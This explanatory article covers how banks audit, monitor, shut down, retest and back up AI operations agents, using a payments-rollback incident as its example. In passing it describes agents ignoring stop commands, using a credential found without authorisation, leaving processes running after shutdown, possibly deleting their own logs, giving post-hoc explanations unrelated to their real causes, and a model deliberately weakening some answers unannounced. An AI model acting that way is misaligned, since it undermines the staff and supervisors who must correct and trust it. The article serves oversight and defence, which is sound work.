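The evidence a bank gathers before launch goes out of date because the model, the agent's instructions and the bank's software keep changing. Agents can also behave in ways that no test revealed, as Naresh Raheja, a former OCC official, told Reuters in a report carried by the Hindustan Times. To notice such behaviour and explain it afterwards, a bank needs a detailed record of what the agent did.

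### Reconstructing a rollback

Suppose that at 3:10 a.m. the payments agent rolled five servers back from version 8.2 of the payment service to version 8.1, and payments on those servers began to fail. Two months later, an auditor asks why. Running the agent again might give a different result, and the supplier may have retired the model by then, so an investigator must be able to reconstruct the rollback from the record alone.

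| What to record | For the rollback at 3:10 a.m. | What the bank can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The alerts, log lines and repair procedure the agent read, exactly as they stood | Whether the agent misread good evidence or followed an outdated page |
| Versions | The model, instructions, tools and permissions in use that night | Which other incidents the same fault could have affected |
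| Tool calls | Each request with its settings, the reply and the time | Whether the agent asked for five servers or 100 |
| Approvals | The person or rule that allowed the rollback, and the evidence available at the time | Whether the approver could have spotted the mistake |
| Results | The version on each server and the share of payments failing, before and after | Which payments to check |

All the systems involved need to keep the same time. If the deployment tooling's clock runs two minutes behind the payment service's, a rollback that started shortly after the failures may appear to have started before them, and investigators could wrongly blame it for them.

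The inputs are the hardest part to keep because they contain customer data. One compromise is to keep them in full for 90 days under restricted access, and to suspend deletion of those linked to an incident under investigation.

### An explanation isn't proof of the cause

The agent can also record its reasons for investigators to read. But a model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text, so when asked after a failure why it acted, it can give an account that fits the visible facts but has little to do with what led to the action. Reasons written before the action are better evidence because knowledge of the outcome can't have shaped them, though they may still omit something that influenced the agent, such as an instruction hidden in a customer's ticket.

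Investigators can compare the agent's explanation with its tool calls. Suppose the agent said it asked for a rollback because memory use was rising. If it requested the memory figures only after asking for the rollback, those figures can't have prompted the rollback request.

Engineers can also test a suspected cause. If they think an outdated repair procedure misled the agent, they can replay the incident 50 times with the procedure and 50 times without it. Suppose the agent asks for the rollback in 40 of the runs with the procedure and in four of the runs without it. The procedure clearly makes the mistake more likely, but it may not have caused this incident, because the agent sometimes makes the same mistake without it. The test requires the same model version, which is another reason to investigate soon.

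### Signals and thresholds

Useful signals about the agent include how many of its changes engineers reverse, how many incidents reopen within a day, and how many requests the runtime check refuses. A rise in the number of customer records the agent reads per incident could mean that somebody has manipulated it, or only that the logs have become noisier. The bank should also monitor the approvers. If they used to take two minutes per request and now take ten seconds, they have probably stopped reading the requests.

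A threshold is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. Suppose the runtime check normally refuses an average of $\mu$ requests a day, independently of one another. The chance of at least $t$ refusals in a day is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

The table assumes that the normal average is two a day and that a fault raises it to six.

| Alarm at | False alarms | Average time to detect the fault |
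|---|---|---|
| 5 refusals in a day | 19 a year | 1.4 days |
| 7 refusals in a day | Fewer than two a year | 2.5 days |
| 9 refusals in a day | One in about 12 years | 6.5 days |

Seven seems reasonable for one signal. But if the bank monitors 30 unrelated signals, each with the same chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off on about 13% of days. The bank might then phone someone at night only for a few important signals and have somebody review the rest each morning.

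Detection within days is too slow for an agent that can change five servers in a minute. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists circuit breakers and rate limits among the safeguards for banks to consider. A circuit breaker is software that automatically blocks further actions when a set limit is crossed. A single attempt by an agent to delete its own activity record, or a single use of an employee's login, should be enough to cut off its access before anyone investigates.

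### When to test again

Steptoe, summarising the OCC's framework, says a single validation may not be enough because of model updates, new prompts and modifications by suppliers. Each kind of change needs different tests.

| Change | Why the old evidence may no longer apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any part of the agent's behaviour may differ | Past incidents, attack tests and a period in shadow mode |
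| New tool | Permitted actions can combine in new ways | Tests of the tool's limits and of sequences that include it |
| Changed instruction or repair procedure | A correction for one fault may affect another | Incidents of the kind it covers, plus a sample of others |
| Wider task or more authority | Nobody has tested the new work | The staged path from the beginning, for the new work only |
| Change in the bank's own systems | A repair that used to be safe may now do harm | Every permitted action on the changed system |

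The last row is easy to forget because nobody has changed the agent. In the payment incident, version 8.2's new storage format made the rollback dangerous.

Mayer Brown advises putting any expansion of an agent's access, connections or autonomy through formal change control, so that somebody notices it. Under the OCC's framework, a bank would also keep an inventory that links each use to its owner, provider, permissions, monitoring and fail-over arrangements. When the bank learns of a model update, it can use the inventory to find every agent that depends on that model.

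Rerunning the old tests once after an update isn't enough. In tests by Bi and colleagues, a cheap model's score varied widely between attempts at the same incidents. A bank that ran its tests only once before and once after an update could mistake that variation for a decline, or miss a real decline.

### Stopping the payments agent

At 3:12 a.m. the on-call engineer sees payments failing on the five servers and decides to stop the agent. The engineer first blocks new actions. The block has to be in the deployment tooling, because agents sometimes carry on after a user tells them to stop. If the bank runs 20 copies of the agent that read the same repair procedure, the engineer should block them all. For a bad rollback, it may be enough to block changes and leave the agent with read access. If the agent might be leaking customer data, the engineer also has to cut off its searches and its connection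 to the model.

Next, the engineer revokes the agent's credentials. Disabling a login doesn't always end sessions that are already open, and a token valid for 30 minutes may work until it expires unless each system checks a list of cancelled tokens. The agent may also have found a credential that nobody gave it, as the agent at PocketOS did, so the bank should replace every password or key that appears in the material the agent read.

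The agent may have started processes that keep running after it is stopped. For example, it might have scheduled an hourly restart of the payment service to limit the memory leak. That job runs under the scheduler's login, so revoking the agent's login doesn't stop it. Several US banks are reviewing kill switches that also identify the processes an agent created, according to the Hindustan Times. Finding these processes is much easier if the bank's systems label every job with the ID of the agent that created it. Engineers should copy the agent's notes and logs before shutting anything down, because a shutdown can erase them.

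Five servers are still running version 8.1 while the other 95 run version 8.2. Engineers can see which changes finished from the log entries written before and after each action. They then have to complete or undo the rest, in this case by reinstalling version 8.2 on the five servers. The program that does this needs its own login, because the kill switch will block the repair too if the program uses the agent's login. Engineers also have to find out what happened to every payment the five servers handled.

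Finally, people or older software take over the agent's work. They need a list of open incidents, recent changes and requests waiting for approval. That list should come from the deployment tooling and the ticket system, because a summary written by the agent may contain the mistake that made the bank stop it.

Someone must also have the authority to do all this at any hour. US examiners ask banks whether they have kill switches and who may step in during a failure, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. Many banks seem to have work left to do. CIMCON, a software supplier, cites a June 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of 230 banking professionals named either kill-switch procedures or the reporting of AI failures to regulators as their least-prepared area. The survey doesn't support CIMCON's conclusion that nearly three in four banks aren't confident they could shut down a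 malfunctioning AI system. It counted people rather than banks and combined two problems in one answer, and even a well-prepared bank has a least-prepared area.

### When stopping the agent causes an outage

Once staff rely on an agent, stopping it can disrupt the service it supports. At BNY, for example, doing the payment agent's checks by hand would take at least ten times as long, judging by Microsoft's figures.

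Suppose an agent at a bank corrects 1,000 payments an hour, as fast as they arrive, and staff can correct only 200. If the bank stops the agent for six hours, a backlog of 4,800 payments builds up. If the agent can correct 1,500 an hour when it restarts, the backlog shrinks by only 500 an hour because new payments keep arriving, so clearing it takes nearly ten more hours. Customers could therefore notice the effects of a six-hour stop for nearly 16 hours.

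If an agent that checks software releases stops, the bank can either hold every release, including urgent security patches, or let releases through unchecked. The bank should choose before the agent stops, and the right choice may be different for a security patch than for a new feature.

Banks can rehearse a shutdown in stages. National Law Review recommends including AI scenarios in tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an incident without touching any systems. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may switch the agent off. But the bank has to switch it off for real to discover, for example, that an engineer's login to the log system expired because the agent had been doing all the searches. The bank could do this first for perhaps an hour on a quiet afternoon, and later without warning. Staff should measure how long the agent's last action took to stop, how many processes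 it left running and how fast the backlog grew. The Hindustan Times reports that US banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

Banks also need to rehearse restarting an agent. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report, says that supervisors want euro zone banks to be able to switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way, and that some firms still have significant gaps. A payments agent restarted with the same outdated procedure, or with mistaken conclusions in its notes, would repeat its error. The bank should correct the cause, clear the notes, repeat the relevant tests and restart the agent with less authority than before.

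The fallback also mustn't depend on whatever has failed. British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, a set-up fully separate from the bank's main technology. Khaleej Times also reports that such systems are expensive to build and maintain. For an operations agent, a cheaper precaution is to keep a printed list of the people to call and to keep the old repair scripts working on a separate machine.

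### When the supplier withdraws the model

A bank may lose access to an agent that is working properly. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Customers had less than five hours' notice. By 9:59 p.m., according to AI Central's *Grounded*, requests to the two models returned errors that directed users to an older model, Opus 4.8.

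Customers lost less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's other models continued to work. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian article from am.ee, reports that running Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and new ones used the customer's default model or Opus 4.8. Firms whose own software called Fable 5 had to switch it to another model. *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report from VTC News, says that Anthropic offered partial refunds only to customers who had bought or upgraded a subscription during a few days in June.

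Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few banks can have relied on it. Withdrawing a model that banks had used for a year would do much more damage. Switching to Opus 4.8 might take an engineer a few minutes, but the bank would not have tested that model with the agent's tools and instructions. Under the bank's own retesting rules, the agent should lose its authority to make changes until it passes the tests again.

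Suppliers can also change a model without withdrawing it. AI Central reports that in its first days, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to requests it classified as work on developing advanced AI models, without any notice to the user. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. After complaints, it apologised and promised to make such restrictions visible, but it kept them. An operations agent would rarely have triggered this restriction. But many banks ask for a fixed model version as a precaution, and this case shows that a supplier can still reduce the quality of some answers under the same version name.

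A bank can run the same few test incidents every day and look for changes in the results. This would catch a general decline in the agent's performance, but it would have missed the restriction on Fable 5 unless one of the tests involved AI development.

### Contracts and exit plans

According to National Law Review, the OCC's framework encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require advance notice of material changes to a model and give them the right to monitor, test, restrict or end the use of a supplier's system. Law firms also recommend terms on incident reports, audit and liability. Mayer Brown suggests that a supplier running the agent should report every action outside the agent's authority, even if the bank can claim compensation only for the serious ones. This is good advice because even a harmless breach shows that a limit doesn't work.

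A small bank has little power to negotiate such terms with a large AI company, and a clause requiring 90 days' notice doesn't help against a government order that takes effect the same evening. The bank may also have no contract with the company that makes the model. As CIMCON points out, a supplier's tool may run on another firm's model, and most supplier checks don't cover that firm. A bank whose monitoring software included an agent built on Fable 5 could have lost that agent without knowing that it used the model. Banks should at least require each supplier to name the models it uses and the model it would switch to.

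EU law makes some of this compulsory. Under DORA, contracts for technology that supports a critical function must give the firm rights of audit and access, require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect its service, and provide for a transition period when the contract ends. The firm must also document and test an exit plan. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects plans for an orderly exit and a "stressed" one, such as after a supplier's failure.

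Exit plans usually assume months of preparation, but Fable 5's customers had hours. For an operations agent, the practical answer is to keep a second model from a different supplier ready and put it through the same tests. The second model needs only enough authority to investigate, and letting both models make changes would double the cost of the evidence. The bank could also choose a backup that it runs on its own computers, which no supplier can switch off. Such models have so far been easier to manipulate with injected text, which is another reason to give the backup only masked data and no authority to make changes.

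### Rules for critical suppliers

British and EU authorities can also supervise important technology suppliers directly. In July 2026 the UK Treasury named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first "critical third parties". National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* adds that EU authorities had designated 19 suppliers under DORA. The Treasury later named five more, including Bloomberg and the payments company Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

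Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine technology providers that Britain has designated as critical third parties. Banks can buy models through some of the designated cloud companies, but the supervision covers only services critical to the whole financial sector. A model that a few banks use for operations may not qualify. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee thinks the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use grows.

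Designation would have made little difference in June, because British regulators couldn't have overruled an American export order. Banks might have received better information, though. Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) says that designated suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers in a major incident. It also says that banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

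### Many banks on the same model

The withdrawal of one model is an inconvenience if every bank has a backup, but a threat to the financial system if many banks rely on that model and have nothing to replace it. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this kind of risk doesn't shrink as it spreads over more firms.

Diversification normally works because separate misfortunes rarely coincide. In the simplest version of their model, applied here to banks, each bank has ordinary losses from its own agents, which average $\mu$. With probability $p$ a year, the shared model fails and costs each bank a further $M$. As the number of banks grows, the average loss per bank in the worst years approaches

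$$\frac{Mp}{1-\tau}+\mu$$

where $1-\tau$ is the share of years counted as the worst and is at least as large as $p$. The number of banks doesn't appear in the result.

Suppose $M$ is £10 million, $p$ is 1% and $\mu$ is £1 million. In the worst 1% of years, the average loss is £11 million per bank. If each bank instead used a model that failed independently, with the same 1% chance, the average loss across a very large number of banks would be about £1.1 million even in the worst years. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but a supervisor who treated the banks on the shared model as diversified would badly underestimate losses in a bad year.

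The argument is weaker if banks that share a model don't all fail together. The rollback in the payment incident went wrong because one bank had changed how it stored payments, and other banks using the same model wouldn't have had that problem. If only 40% of banks are exposed to the common failure, the loss in the worst years falls from £11 million to £5 million per bank. Almost no other banks would be exposed to a failure caused by one bank's storage format, but nearly all would be exposed to a suspension that takes effect everywhere on one evening.

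Prevention can do as much as variety. For irreversible harm such as a data leak, Nagaraj and Lee find that the additional risk from a common failure depends on

$$g(1-c)$$

where $g$ is the share of agents exposed and $c$ is the share of that additional risk that preventive limits remove. If every agent is exposed and the limits remove 60% of it, the result is 0.4, the same as if only 40% of agents were exposed and there were no limits. Detecting the leak afterwards doesn't enter the formula.

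Using different models helps less than one might expect, because attacks that beat one model often work on others too, as Dziemian and colleagues found. Faults can also spread between agents. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of this spread, an outbreak dies out if each affected agent passes the fault to fewer than one other on average. If each passes it to an average of 0.8 others through shared tools and logins, and 0.4 through messages that persuade another agent to act, an outbreak would die out with either route alone. With both routes, the average is 1.2, and an outbreak could reach about 31% of a very large network. This total assumes that an agent affected through one route spreads the fault through both. Operations agents at different banks seldom exchange messages, so for now this risk matters mostly within a single bank or at a supplier that serves several.

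Agents on entirely different models could still fail together if they copied one another more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee call this increase in copying a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for financial professionals. Instructions to maximise profit led the models to copy more, but nobody has tested whether stress does too.

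The strongest objection to variety is that it could make each bank less safe. Models differ greatly in how well they resist prompt injection, and a bank that chose a weaker one for the sake of the system would take on more risk and bear the whole cost, while most of the benefit went to others. Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that banks acting separately will tend to underfund preventive measures. A bank has better reasons of its own to keep a tested backup, which protects it from a supplier's suspension and also makes a simultaneous failure less likely.

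A bank can't tell how many others would fail along with it, because it doesn't know which models they use, but a banking supervisor could ask them. According to Khaleej Times, euro zone banks already have to map their use of AI, including at their suppliers. If banks include each agent's model and backup model in those maps, supervisors could see whether, for example, half the banks in a country rely on the same model and the same backup.
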